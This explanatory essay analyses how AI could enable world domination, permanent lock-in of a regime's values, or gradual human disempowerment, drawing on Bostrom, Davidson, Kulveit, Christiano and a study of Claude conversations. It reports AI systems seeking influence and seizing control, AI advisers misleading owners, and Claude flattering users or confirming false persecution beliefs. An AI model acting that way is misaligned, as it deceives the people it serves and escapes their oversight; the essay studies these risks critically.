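From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, which retells Bostrom's account, describes serious discussion of how to use this lead. One option was to build up the arsenal, threaten the Soviet Union, and attack if the threat failed. Another was to place nuclear technology under international control. The United States proposed this in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan, which would have let the Americans keep their bombs until an inspection system was working.

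The Americans may have lacked the power to rule the world in the late 1940s. They had nine atomic bombs in July 1946 and 50 in July 1948, and a team of 39 men needed about two days to assemble one. In May 1949, a committee of American officers estimated that dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industry by 30% to 40%. The committee did not expect this to force a surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe.

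American leaders also misjudged how long their monopoly would last. In September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test and before American analysts had confirmed it, the Central Intelligence Agency still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Leaders who expect their monopoly to last four more years feel less pressure to act before it ends.

Many Americans did not want to rule the world. Voters wanted their soldiers home, and the armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to fewer than two million in 1947. Bostrom gives more general reasons why governments avoid trying to rule the world. A comfortable country could lose much more than it would gain, officials follow rules against unprovoked attacks, and large organisations find it hard to agree on a risky plan. He expects these factors to restrain a superintelligent machine less.

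If a shortage of bombs was the main thing that kept the United States from using its nuclear monopoly to rule the world, that history offers little reassurance about a larger lead. Someone with far better AI might be able to disable an enemy's weapons cheaply and without killing millions. If the main obstacle was American restraint, the outcome would depend on who held the lead. An elected government might hold back for the same reasons as in 1945, but a group that had just seized power by force would have shown that it lacked some of those scruples, and it would no longer answer to voters.

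### Conquests by small forces

Small forces with better technology have sometimes dominated much larger societies. In the early sixteenth century, Portugal had little more than a million people, and probably never had more than 10,000 able-bodied men in Asia. In 1511, Afonso de Albuquerque used about 1,200 men to capture Malacca, the port that controlled the main sea route between India and China. From Malacca, Goa and Hormuz, the Portuguese made merchants across much of the Indian Ocean buy passes to sail, and used cannon against ships without a pass.

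The Portuguese ruled some ports and sea routes but very little land. They failed to take Aden in 1513, and Chinese fleets defeated them in 1521 and 1522. In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), the political scientist J. C. Sharman argues that Europeans of this period had no general military superiority over Asian powers. In his account, the Portuguese survived by finding local allies and deferring to strong rulers on land, who cared less about the sea.

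Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell to him in August 1521. Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) emphasises steel weapons, horses and the diseases the Spaniards brought. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) gives far more weight to Indigenous allies, who outnumbered the Spaniards many times over in the final siege.

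The order of events supports Restall over any explanation based on technology alone. In the summer of 1520, the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital with heavy losses. Smallpox struck the city that autumn and killed the new emperor. Cortés then returned with reinforcements and tens of thousands of allies. Technology may still have helped him win those allies, because the Tlaxcalans, his most important partners, had fought the Spaniards before joining them.

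Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued in a 2020 essay that the conquests of Cortés, Albuquerque and Francisco Pizarro in Peru are precedents for a takeover by AI. Albuquerque's case is useful because disease can't explain it. The conquests suggest that a small group needs a moderate technological lead and enemies who are already divided, as today's states are. They also suggest that such a group depends on its allies. Cortés's Tlaxcalan allies could have changed sides, but a group with enough obedient machines would not need allies.

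### How one economy could outgrow the others

A country might also reach a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers whether the country leading in AI could grow its economy until every other was tiny by comparison.

If every economy grows at the same steady rate, such as 5% a year, a country that produces 60% of the world's output will keep producing 60%. Davidson's argument therefore requires growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger. He thinks AI and robots could cause this, because a country could spend its output on building more of them, and they would produce still more output. Most economists do not expect such an acceleration.

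In the simplest version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If it starts with output Y₀, its output after t years is Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where k is the growth rate per unit of output. Suppose k is 0.001, the leader starts with 60 units of output, and the rest of the world, trading as a single economy, starts with 40. The leader initially grows at 6% a year and the rest of the world at 4%.

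| Year | Leader's output | Output of the rest | Leader's share | Time until the leader doubles again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 8 years 4 months |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% | 3 years 4 months |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 10 months |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% | 4 months |
| 16.6 | 15,000 | 119 | 99% | 12 days |

Little seems to happen for ten years, and nearly all of the gap opens in the last two. Shortly after the final row, the formula goes to infinity, like the one for AI research, so real growth would have to slow before then. The leader would reach 99% only if factories and robots could double in about two weeks.

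The leader also has to start with more than half of the world's output. The United States now produces about a quarter, and together with its allies it produces more than half. If the United States tried to grow alone, other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. Davidson thinks AI could lift the American share to about 70%, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be 73%. The share itself could not rise eightfold, because it would exceed 100%.

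No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines and materials from many countries. Davidson imagines that suddenly ending trade could cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A leading country whose economy doubled every few months would soon recover from that, and might get what it wanted by threatening to cut off trade.

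He is more worried about diffusion, the spread of technology from the country that invents it to countries that copy it. Japan and China both grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing methods. Rivals can take apart a robot, hire away engineers or train their own AI on a foreign model's answers. The leading country's companies would also want to sell abroad. If American AI taught German workers to build better robots in German factories, both the robots and the factories that made the next generation would be in Germany.

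Davidson concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the rest only through a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself, against the interests of its own exporters. He says a bloc of allied countries might make this effort to outgrow authoritarian rivals, as might a small group that had seized one state and wanted to rule the others. In the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a reader replied that leaks would become much rarer once AI systems had replaced human staff, since rivals would have nobody to bribe or recruit. That would help protect secrets inside a data centre, but not the technology in robots that customers had already bought.

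A single company would find this harder than a country would. Davidson supposes that an AI company with a temporary monopoly acquires $1 trillion of factories and machines, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the monopoly lasted another nine months, the company would have to double its capital every month to overtake everyone else in that time. Davidson at first expected capital to double about once a year soon after AI could do all human work, and at that rate the company would need almost nine years. He later decided that faster growth was more plausible, because by then AI would have improved well beyond the ability to do all human work.

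Even a country that outgrew all the others might lose its lead once it ran out of new technology to invent and the others caught up. Davidson suggests that it could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space while it was ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever collected the rest would have an enormous advantage. It is unclear why other countries would let one country take it all.

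Economists have begun to study a milder form of this danger. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a "tail risk", an unlikely outcome with very large effects, in which the world economy becomes so concentrated that democratic institutions break down.

### Whether rivals would let it happen

Davidson deliberately leaves out military retaliation, which may be the strongest objection to the economic route. Producing more than other countries does not directly give a country control over them. North Korea's economy is roughly a thousandth the size of the American one, but its nuclear weapons make trying to govern it very dangerous. A country with 99% of the world's output would still need a way to disarm the others.

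Rivals might also act long before that. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* predicts a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival approaching supremacy in AI would hack the rival's systems or destroy its data centres, and the expectation of such an attack would deter everyone from seeking supremacy.

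This works only if rivals notice in time and know what to hit. They could count data centres from satellites, but they might miss an advance in software, and a government that feared sabotage could scatter or bury its computers. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, raises the possibility that the leader could use its better AI to interfere with its rivals' projects first. The faster AI improves, the less time rivals have to decide whether to risk a war over something that has not happened yet.

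### What would make a dystopia permanent

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), describes three kinds of unrecoverable dystopia, which differ in who wants them.

- In an *undesired* dystopia, almost nobody wants the world they live in, but they cannot coordinate to change it.
- In an *enforced* dystopia, a small group wants that world and imposes it on everyone else.
- In a *desired* dystopia, most people want it, because of a mistaken ideology or a moral blind spot that they never correct.

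A small group that seized power would at first create a dystopia imposed by force. If it controlled schools and the media for long enough, its subjects' grandchildren might come to want the system, and the group would then need less force to maintain it.

Ord counts such a world as an existential catastrophe if entering it destroys nearly all of humanity's chances of a good future, even if it doesn't last forever. A tyranny that lasted a thousand years and then ended in human extinction would qualify, because people would already have lost their chance to change course.

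### How regimes end, and what technology could change

Popular uprisings rarely remove dictators. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Members of their own regimes removed 205 of them, popular uprisings 32, and foreign intervention 16. A regime often survives the loss of its leader, so these figures don't show how often regimes fall.

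A ruler with machine soldiers and thorough surveillance would have less to fear from both insiders and crowds. Romania's dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, fell in December 1989 after his army stopped defending him, and machine soldiers might have kept defending him. AI could also read every message between officials, which earlier secret police never had enough staff to do. But somebody would still have to control the machines, and the few people with access to them would become the insiders the ruler most needed to watch.

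Succession has changed regimes even when nobody rebelled. In a 2005 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and that China let people resume fairly normal lives after Mao's. Longer lifespans could postpone succession. A ruler might also leave an AI in charge to keep following his instructions after his death, or use brain scans to test whether a chosen heir was sincere.

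Rulers sometimes lose faith in their own system. Mikhail Gorbachev rose through the Communist Party and then loosened its control over the Soviet Union, partly because he could see how far the country had fallen behind the West. Caplan thinks totalitarian states face a dilemma here. If they let future leaders learn about freer countries, those leaders may stop believing in the system, but if they keep future leaders ignorant, the states fall behind their rivals.

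Rivals can also destroy a regime directly, as the Allies did to Nazi Germany in 1945 and Vietnam did to the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia in 1979. A government that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies, and its future leaders would have no freer country to compare it with. Caplan therefore considers movement towards world government the main political danger, and anything that solves the problem of succession the main technological danger.

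### Caplan's estimate

Caplan developed this argument in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. He repeated the figure on Econlib (2008) and admitted that it involves guesswork. Because the estimate requires the government to last as well as emerge, his estimate for emergence alone must be higher.

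In the chapter, he also says he would lower his estimate to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall during the thousand years, and raise it to 25% if the number fell to one. These figures are no more rigorous than the 5%, but they show that he mostly fears the loss of outside rivals.

Caplan also warns that exaggerated fears of other disasters might persuade people to accept a world government, and so bring about something worse. Bostrom thinks a world government could help prevent arms races. They agree that a bad world government would be very hard to escape, and disagree mainly about how likely a world government is to be bad.

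Caplan says he has never lost sleep over the threat, because no sensible person worries about a one-in-a-million risk to his own life. But his 5% estimate, spread evenly over a thousand years, comes to about 0.4% in an 80-year lifetime, thousands of times more than one in a million. The two claims are consistent only if he expects almost all of the danger to come after his lifetime. He also wrote before AI had made much of the progress that now worries people.

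### How AI could preserve a regime's aims

"AGI and Lock-in" (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is the fullest argument that a regime could last far longer than any in history. Lock-in generally means that a state of affairs has become nearly impossible to reverse. According to *What is lock-in?*, Riedel uses the term more narrowly, for an AGI-run singleton whose values do not change over time.

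Human institutions drift because every generation has to teach the next. A constitution may survive word for word while judges change what it means. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI could prevent this drift because people can copy software exactly. A regime could store complete AI systems that understood its founders' aims in detail, or perhaps digital copies of the founders' minds. If a new question arose centuries later, the regime could restart an original copy and ask for its judgement.

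Computers already correct decay in stored data by comparing several copies and accepting the majority version. If each of three copies has a 1% chance of corruption in a given year, and the regime repairs them at the end of the year, the chance that at least two are corrupted in the same year is only about 0.03%. More copies would reduce this further, and copies in distant places could survive a local disaster.

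This calculation holds only if the copies fail independently. If they all had the same flaw from their original training, comparing them would not reveal it. The scheme also needs AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their makers intend, and nobody yet knows how to build these. If the founders got the goals slightly wrong, the scheme would preserve that mistake too.

Finnveden and colleagues conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue the same aims for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They claim that this is technically possible, but do not argue that the powers would agree to it. A small group acting alone would first have to dominate the world.

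### Reasons to doubt that such rule would last

Even people who take lock-in seriously have called the case for it weak. Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* describes its author's earlier discussion of societies that stay stable for billions of years as "pretty hand-wavy". "AGI and Lock-in" later added much of the missing detail about computers, but less about politics.

In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin rates a totalitarian takeover of the world as less plausible than a catastrophic war, because totalitarian states are rare. He instead expects a moderate increase in authoritarian government, which would be less severe and easier to reverse. He says his ratings come from intuition.

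To last for a very long time, a regime would also need a very low risk of falling in any given year. A regime with a 1% annual risk has an even chance of surviving 69 years, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving a thousand. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, it would have to keep the annual risk below about 0.07%, and for a million years, below about 0.00007%. These figures assume a constant risk, but a regime that survived its first century might use that time to remove whatever still threatened it.

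An objection from evolutionary biology is that anything static eventually loses to something that adapts. Over thousands of generations, a regime's subjects would evolve traits that helped them resist it. If the regime kept its values fixed, it would be too rigid to respond, and if it adapted, it would no longer be the same regime. But a ruler can keep a goal fixed and change the methods, as a chess program does when it tries new moves to win. AI could also learn far faster than humans evolve, so a fixed goal alone would not make it easy to defeat.

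Politics among the founders may be a bigger obstacle. Before they could lock in their values, they would have to agree on which values to keep and trust one another while they built the system. Each would know that whoever wrote the final version could cut the others out, and rulers are most often overthrown by insiders. A single dictator would not need to bargain with anyone, but he would have to give up his freedom to change his mind. If he kept the power to rewrite the system's instructions, a rival or an heir could later use it too.

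## Harms that build up gradually

People could also lose control of their future through many small changes, none of which decides the outcome on its own, even without runaway technology or a seizure of power. Decades of fishing depleted the cod stock off Newfoundland until it collapsed in the early 1990s, and unusually cold water may have contributed. A language can disappear without any collapse. Parents speak the majority language to their children because it will help them find work, and eventually nobody speaks the old one.

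Writers on AI have described two gradual catastrophes. In one, damage accumulates until society is so fragile that a shock destroys it. In the other, people lose their influence over society, though life may go on smoothly and even prosperously as this happens.

### Small harms that end in a collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" existential catastrophes. An abrupt, large-scale event causes a decisive catastrophe. One of the paper's examples is a superintelligent machine that seizes the world's resources because someone told it to make paperclips. In an accumulative catastrophe, a series of smaller disruptions makes society less and less able to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

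Kasirzadeh contrasts the accumulative route with Toby Ord's statement that an existential catastrophe is "a single decisive event". Ord does recognise gradual causes such as climate change, which he describes as the combined effect of small choices by everyone in the world. A slow decline might also contain a last moment when people could still have recovered, so the two views may be closer than they seem. Kasirzadeh's main addition is the causal claim that if years of smaller harms have made society fragile, preventing one shock leaves it exposed to the next.

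Suppose a society can survive any shock smaller than its resilience, which starts at 100. New harms lower its resilience by 5 points a year, and repairs restore 3. In year 10 its resilience is 80, so it survives a shock of 50. In year 30 its resilience is 40, and the same shock destroys it. If repairs had restored 5 points a year, it would have survived the shock in either year. The accumulative hypothesis therefore depends on harms outpacing repairs for a long time. Kasirzadeh thinks they could, because a society's capacity to correct itself shrinks as the damage spreads.

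She uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another, to trace how this might happen. A disturbance starts in one place, spreads to connected parts, grows as they react, and may finally push the whole system past a threshold. She looks mainly at the economy, politics and the military. For example, a government might increase AI surveillance, citizens might resist, and the government might respond with still more surveillance.

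In the accumulative scenario, many different AI systems each disturb only a few parts of society, but their effects combine and amplify one another. The paperclip machine, by contrast, is a single system that disturbs every important part of society and becomes harder to stop with each resource it gains.

Kasirzadeh's worked scenario, "the perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Hackers use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids and communications. Constant surveillance discourages people from speaking freely.

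Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI had already made unstable. People riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. AI systems in healthcare and communications start to fail as conditions change. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

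The attack in this scenario cuts power across three continents, which would be a disaster even for a healthy society. It is therefore unclear how much the earlier harms contributed to the collapse.

Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, but Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. She points to COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic supports her claim about how far a shock can travel, but not the claim that recovery may be impossible, since the world economy shrank by about 3% in 2020 and grew by about 6% in 2021.

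Another objection is that nobody can track so many interacting harms. She replies that the real world is this complicated, so a simpler model would be misleading. She adds that oversight bodies could watch for warning signs, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. But she does not say where the critical thresholds lie. Until someone can estimate them, a society near collapse may look much like one with ordinary, repairable problems.

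### Losing influence without a collapse

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose their influence even if no shock ever comes and AI systems never coordinate to seize power. Companies, governments and individuals would each replace people with AI because it worked better or cost less. The argument makes six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
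2. They serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, and partly because they cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If they needed people less, people would have less influence of both kinds, and the results could drift away from what people want.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system makes trouble in the others worse, as when a company uses its wealth to change the law.
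6. If all of them drift together, people could become unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable even to stay alive.

Kulveit and colleagues call a system "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want. People align institutions *explicitly* when they vote, strike or boycott a company. *Implicit* alignment happens without deliberate effort, because institutions need people. A city gets its coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want wages, and because customers have earned money to spend. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of output, and about 60% of output goes to workers. An economy in which AI did most of the work, mostly for other AI systems, could grow without giving people what they want.

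An institution can depend on people and still treat them terribly, as plantation owners treated the enslaved workers who made them rich. Kulveit and colleagues accept that economies and states have often done appalling things. They claim only that the need for human labour has always left people some influence, and that systems that failed to meet people's basic needs eventually collapsed.

### How the loss would spread

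A loss of influence could begin in the economy and reach the state through taxes. If a government collects $80 billion a year from workers and $20 billion from companies, it would lose four-fifths of its revenue if the workers refused to pay. If AI did most of the work, so that workers paid only $20 billion while taxes on AI profits brought in $400 billion, the same refusal would cost the government less than 5% of its revenue.

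Governments have also wanted educated citizens because they made the economy more productive. According to Kulveit and colleagues, this encouraged states to fund schools and extend political rights. A government funded by AI profits would lose much of that incentive.

States that live on oil revenue offer a partial test. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, makes the comparison and asserts that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia, a rich country whose government has long given its citizens subsidies and public jobs. But Saudis have never elected a national legislature, so they are a good example of people who live comfortably with little say in how they are governed. Norway found oil in 1969 and has remained a strong democracy. Its democratic institutions were older than its oil industry, which suggests such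 institutions can survive a new source of revenue, though Norwegians still do most of their country's work.

If people lost their wages, the government could use its AI taxes to pay everyone an income. That would protect them from poverty, but they would rely more on a state over which they had less influence, and the state could threaten to withhold the income. *Position* recommends that governments tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Such a tax could pay for support, but it would also make governments depend more on AI for revenue.

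The change could then spread to culture. A government that regulated AI-made news and entertainment to protect people from manipulation would gain more control over what they knew. AI companies could spend their profits on persuading voters and lawmakers to favour automation, as tobacco companies did for decades with smoking. In the past, an idea that badly harmed its believers tended to disappear when their communities failed. AI systems could keep spreading such an idea no matter how few people still believed it. If public opinion and the law came to favour automation, companies would replace more workers, and people would lose still more of their economic influence.

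People might end up relatively or absolutely disempowered. In *relative* disempowerment, they may live better than today but control less and less of what happens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but whose cultures have little influence within modern states. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

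| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People stay prosperous but command a shrinking share of resources | AI outbids people for land and energy until they cannot afford necessities |
| Culture | Human art flourishes, but AI makes most of what people read and watch | AI-made culture manipulates people or becomes impossible for them to understand |
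| State | People still vote, but AI drafts, interprets and applies the laws | The state treats people as a security risk and shuts them out of decisions |

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that disempowerment would be permanent only if people also lost for good any realistic way to regain their influence.

### Christiano's slow failure

In March 2019, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, described a similar decline in the first half of his essay *What failure looks like*. He thought AI would make it much easier to achieve goals that people can measure quickly, and help less with other goals. A campaign can test thousands of messages to find those that persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but trial and error is much less useful for finding out whether electing her would help create the society Bob wants. Measures can also be improved in harmful ways. Police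 can reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them, and an AI system searching for any way to lower the figure may well find the second method.

For a while, people notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to correct without AI, and that AI also works towards something measurable. Companies make record profits by manipulating customers. Investors try to change the world with their money, and their AI advisers convince them that they have succeeded. Countries that slow down fall behind. Educated people disagree about whether anything has gone wrong, partly because people really are getting richer. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper", after the line by Eliot from which Bostrom also took his term "whimpers". The second half of the essay describes AI systems that seek influence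 for themselves and cause a sudden breakdown.

Christiano assumes that developers have failed to make AI do what they intend. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if each AI system did what it was told, because the companies and states giving the instructions would have less and less reason to serve people.

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote "AGI and Lock-in", objected in the online discussion of Christiano's essay that such a halfway state would be unstable. He argued that if AI were fairly well aligned, people would use it to build better aligned AI and repair the damage, unless they had already lost the power to do so, in which case they would soon lose almost all control. Christiano agreed that the slow stage might be brief, perhaps a year or so before AI took control by force, and that his account was misleading about this. He had focused on that stage because he thought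 it was the last one in which people could still prevent the outcome.

In a 2021 interview on AXRP, he argued that people could not simply reverse course after delegating their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, because those systems would be doing almost everything in the world and could stop anyone who tried to take the work back.

### Whether people would let it happen

Automation has usually made people richer in the long run. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people free to do more complicated work, which AI might now do too. People could lose their work as horses did. Railways increased the demand for horses, because goods still had to be carried to and from the station, but tractors and lorries later replaced them. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about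 26 million in the 1910s to about three million in 1960.

So far there is little sign that AI is making human workers unnecessary. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) reports that labour-market projections point to people changing jobs more than to work disappearing, and predicts that human work will shift towards supervision and judgement. But projections are weak evidence about AI that nobody has built yet, and supervisors have influence only while they understand the work well enough to overrule it. Rising wages would not be conclusive evidence either. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow at first and then collapse shortly before automation is complete.

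Unlike the horses that engines replaced, people own property. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn wages, competition among them might keep those wages very low, since anyone could copy an AI worker, and governments could tax whatever they earned. On this view, humanity as a whole would lose nothing, but most people could lose a great deal because ownership is concentrated. The richest tenth of American households, for example, own about nine-tenths of all household-held shares.

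David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that owners can lose wealth and influence too. English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet they mostly missed out on the wealth it created. Kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. But the aristocrats lost out to other people, who could own businesses and win the vote. To displace owners in the same way, AI systems would need a means of keeping what they earned, such as a legal right to property, or owners who no longer checked how their AI spent the money.

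Matthew Barnett, commenting on an online post about Kulveit (2025), suggested that a gradual, peaceful loss of human influence could be good from an impartial point of view. He compared it to the aristocracy's loss of influence, which few people regret. Davidson thinks that well-aligned AI might make better decisions than people, and that refusing to hand decisions over to it could be a grave mistake. Someone could agree with either of them and still object to a handover that people never chose and could not reverse.

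Loyal AI advisers might warn people in time. Davidson finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose power if truthful AI warned them beforehand. They would have every reason to cooperate, and each would have few others to bargain with. Unless AI is misaligned, he therefore expects a gradual process to leave a small elite in charge. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This guess comes from rough notes he wrote after a couple of days with the paper.

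However, good advice does not ensure that people act on it together. Climate scientists have warned governments clearly for decades, yet global emissions were still rising in 2024. The most capable AI may also work for companies and governments, and a company's AI could be perfectly loyal to the company while manipulating its customers.

Davidson himself describes how people might choose to ignore the warnings. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI developers and hundreds of smaller firms compete for customers, who prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant dangers. People who insist on truthful AI tend to disapprove of the AI business and start fewer AI companies, so they control less and less of the economy. He found this version of the argument more convincing than he had expected.

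A slow process would also give voters time to understand it and respond. Davidson thinks that when these problems appear, people will have AI to help them and will be much better able to deal with them than they are today. People do not always accept AI quietly, and local protests have stopped American data centres. Kulveit and colleagues reply that voters become less able to resist as the problem grows, because they come to depend on government payments and on AI for their news. This reply is much stronger late in the process than early. While most people still work, pay taxes and serve in armies, they have the leverage to change course, but they would need to know how much influence they were losing in order to use it in time.

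### Attempts to measure the loss

Kulveit and colleagues propose several metrics, including AI's share of national output, counted separately from labour and capital; the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes; and the share of popular media that people create. Labour's share of income has the longest record. They put it at around 60% in the United States for over a century. But a narrower official series, covering American businesses outside farming, fell from about 63% in 2000 to about 57% in 2016 and about 54% in late 2025, its lowest level since it began in 1947.

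Two-thirds of that fall came before 2016, long before companies used today's AI. A fall in labour's share also does not show that humans have lost influence, because the income may have moved from workers to shareholders, who are also human.

*The Iceberg Index* (2025), from researchers at MIT, Oak Ridge National Laboratory and other institutions, measures what AI could do, whether or not employers use it. It simulates 151 million American workers with over 32,000 skills across 3,000 counties. For each occupation, it estimates the share of wage value that comes from skills AI can perform. Output, income and unemployment together explain less than 5% of the variation in these scores, so ordinary statistics may not show where AI could soon affect work. A high score does not mean that anyone will lose a job, because employers might ignore AI or use it to help workers do their jobs.

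*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied individual people instead of whole economies. The team, which included Anthropic staff and two people who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude on Anthropic's consumer website between 12 and 19 December 2025. They had AI read the conversations to keep users' messages private.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person holds false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acts against their own values. For example, someone who wants to save a forest might ask an AI to write a public comment on a plan to clear it. If they submit a comment that misstates their position, they have acted against their values even though they understood the facts. Losing a skill does not by itself disempower someone in this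 sense, for example if they can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation.

A conversation rarely reveals a user's true values, so the study mainly measured the potential for such harm. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. A conversation would be rated mild if the user asked whether to send a message now, and severe if they handed over many decisions in different areas of life.

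Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 of the 1.5 million. The severe rates for value judgements and actions were lower but still above one in 10,000. In some of these conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages that users appeared to send unchanged. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

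Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had actually occurred, such as regret over a message or actions based on a false belief. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. Many cases probably went uncounted, since people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

The severe ratings could also be too high. Opus 4.5 came within one level of the human rating over 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale this counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe". Severe cases are so rare that even a low error rate matters. If Opus wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076% rated severe.

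In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, but different people may have started to give feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more. Users also gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average. This fits Davidson's scenario in which customers prefer flattering AI, and suggests that companies that train AI to please users may not produce advisers that give unwelcome warnings.

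The study measures what happens to people in single conversations, not whether they are excluded from the economy or the state, but Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible link between the two. They expect teams of people and AI to outcompete people who work alone before AI competes with people directly. If the human members of those teams routinely let AI judge and decide for them, important work could stop reflecting human values while people still appeared to be in charge.

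## How sudden and gradual catastrophes are told apart

In September 1973, Chile's armed forces overthrew the elected government in a single day. The Aral Sea shrank to a tenth of its original size over nearly half a century after Soviet planners diverted its rivers to grow cotton. Almost anyone would call the coup sudden and the loss of the sea gradual, but that judgment could rest on at least five criteria, each of which misclassifies some cases: how fast the change happened, whether a single event decided the outcome, whether anyone intended it, whether people could see it happening, and when it became irreversible.

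### The five criteria

Speed separates the sudden Chilean coup from the gradual drying of the Aral Sea, but it puts two scenarios described earlier in the wrong order. Freitas's slow-working replicators, a runaway scenario, would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere, while Christiano thought the gradual stage of losing control to AI might last only about a year.

The European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes "high velocity" risks as those that can materialise rapidly and may outpace the measures against them. Comparing a risk's speed with people's ability to respond is more useful than counting days, but this comparison alone would make climate change a fast catastrophe, because it has outpaced the response for decades.

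A single decisive event is easy to find in Napoleon's coup of November 1799, which ended the previous French government within two days. It is much harder to find in Hitler's seizure of power, which most people would also call sudden. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, his government suspended civil liberties in February, and in March it gained the power to make laws without parliament's approval. He took over the president's powers in August 1934. Historians could defend any of these dates as decisive. A gradual harm may also end in a decisive event, such as the cyberattack in Kasirzadeh's scenario.

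Intention does not reliably separate sudden catastrophes from gradual ones. The Chilean generals meant to seize power, while the Soviet planners were trying to grow cotton, but a deliberate seizure of power can also be gradual. In the late 1940s, Hungary's communist leader, Mátyás Rákosi, eliminated rival parties piece by piece, a method that became known as "salami tactics". An accident can also be sudden, as a release of gray goo would be.

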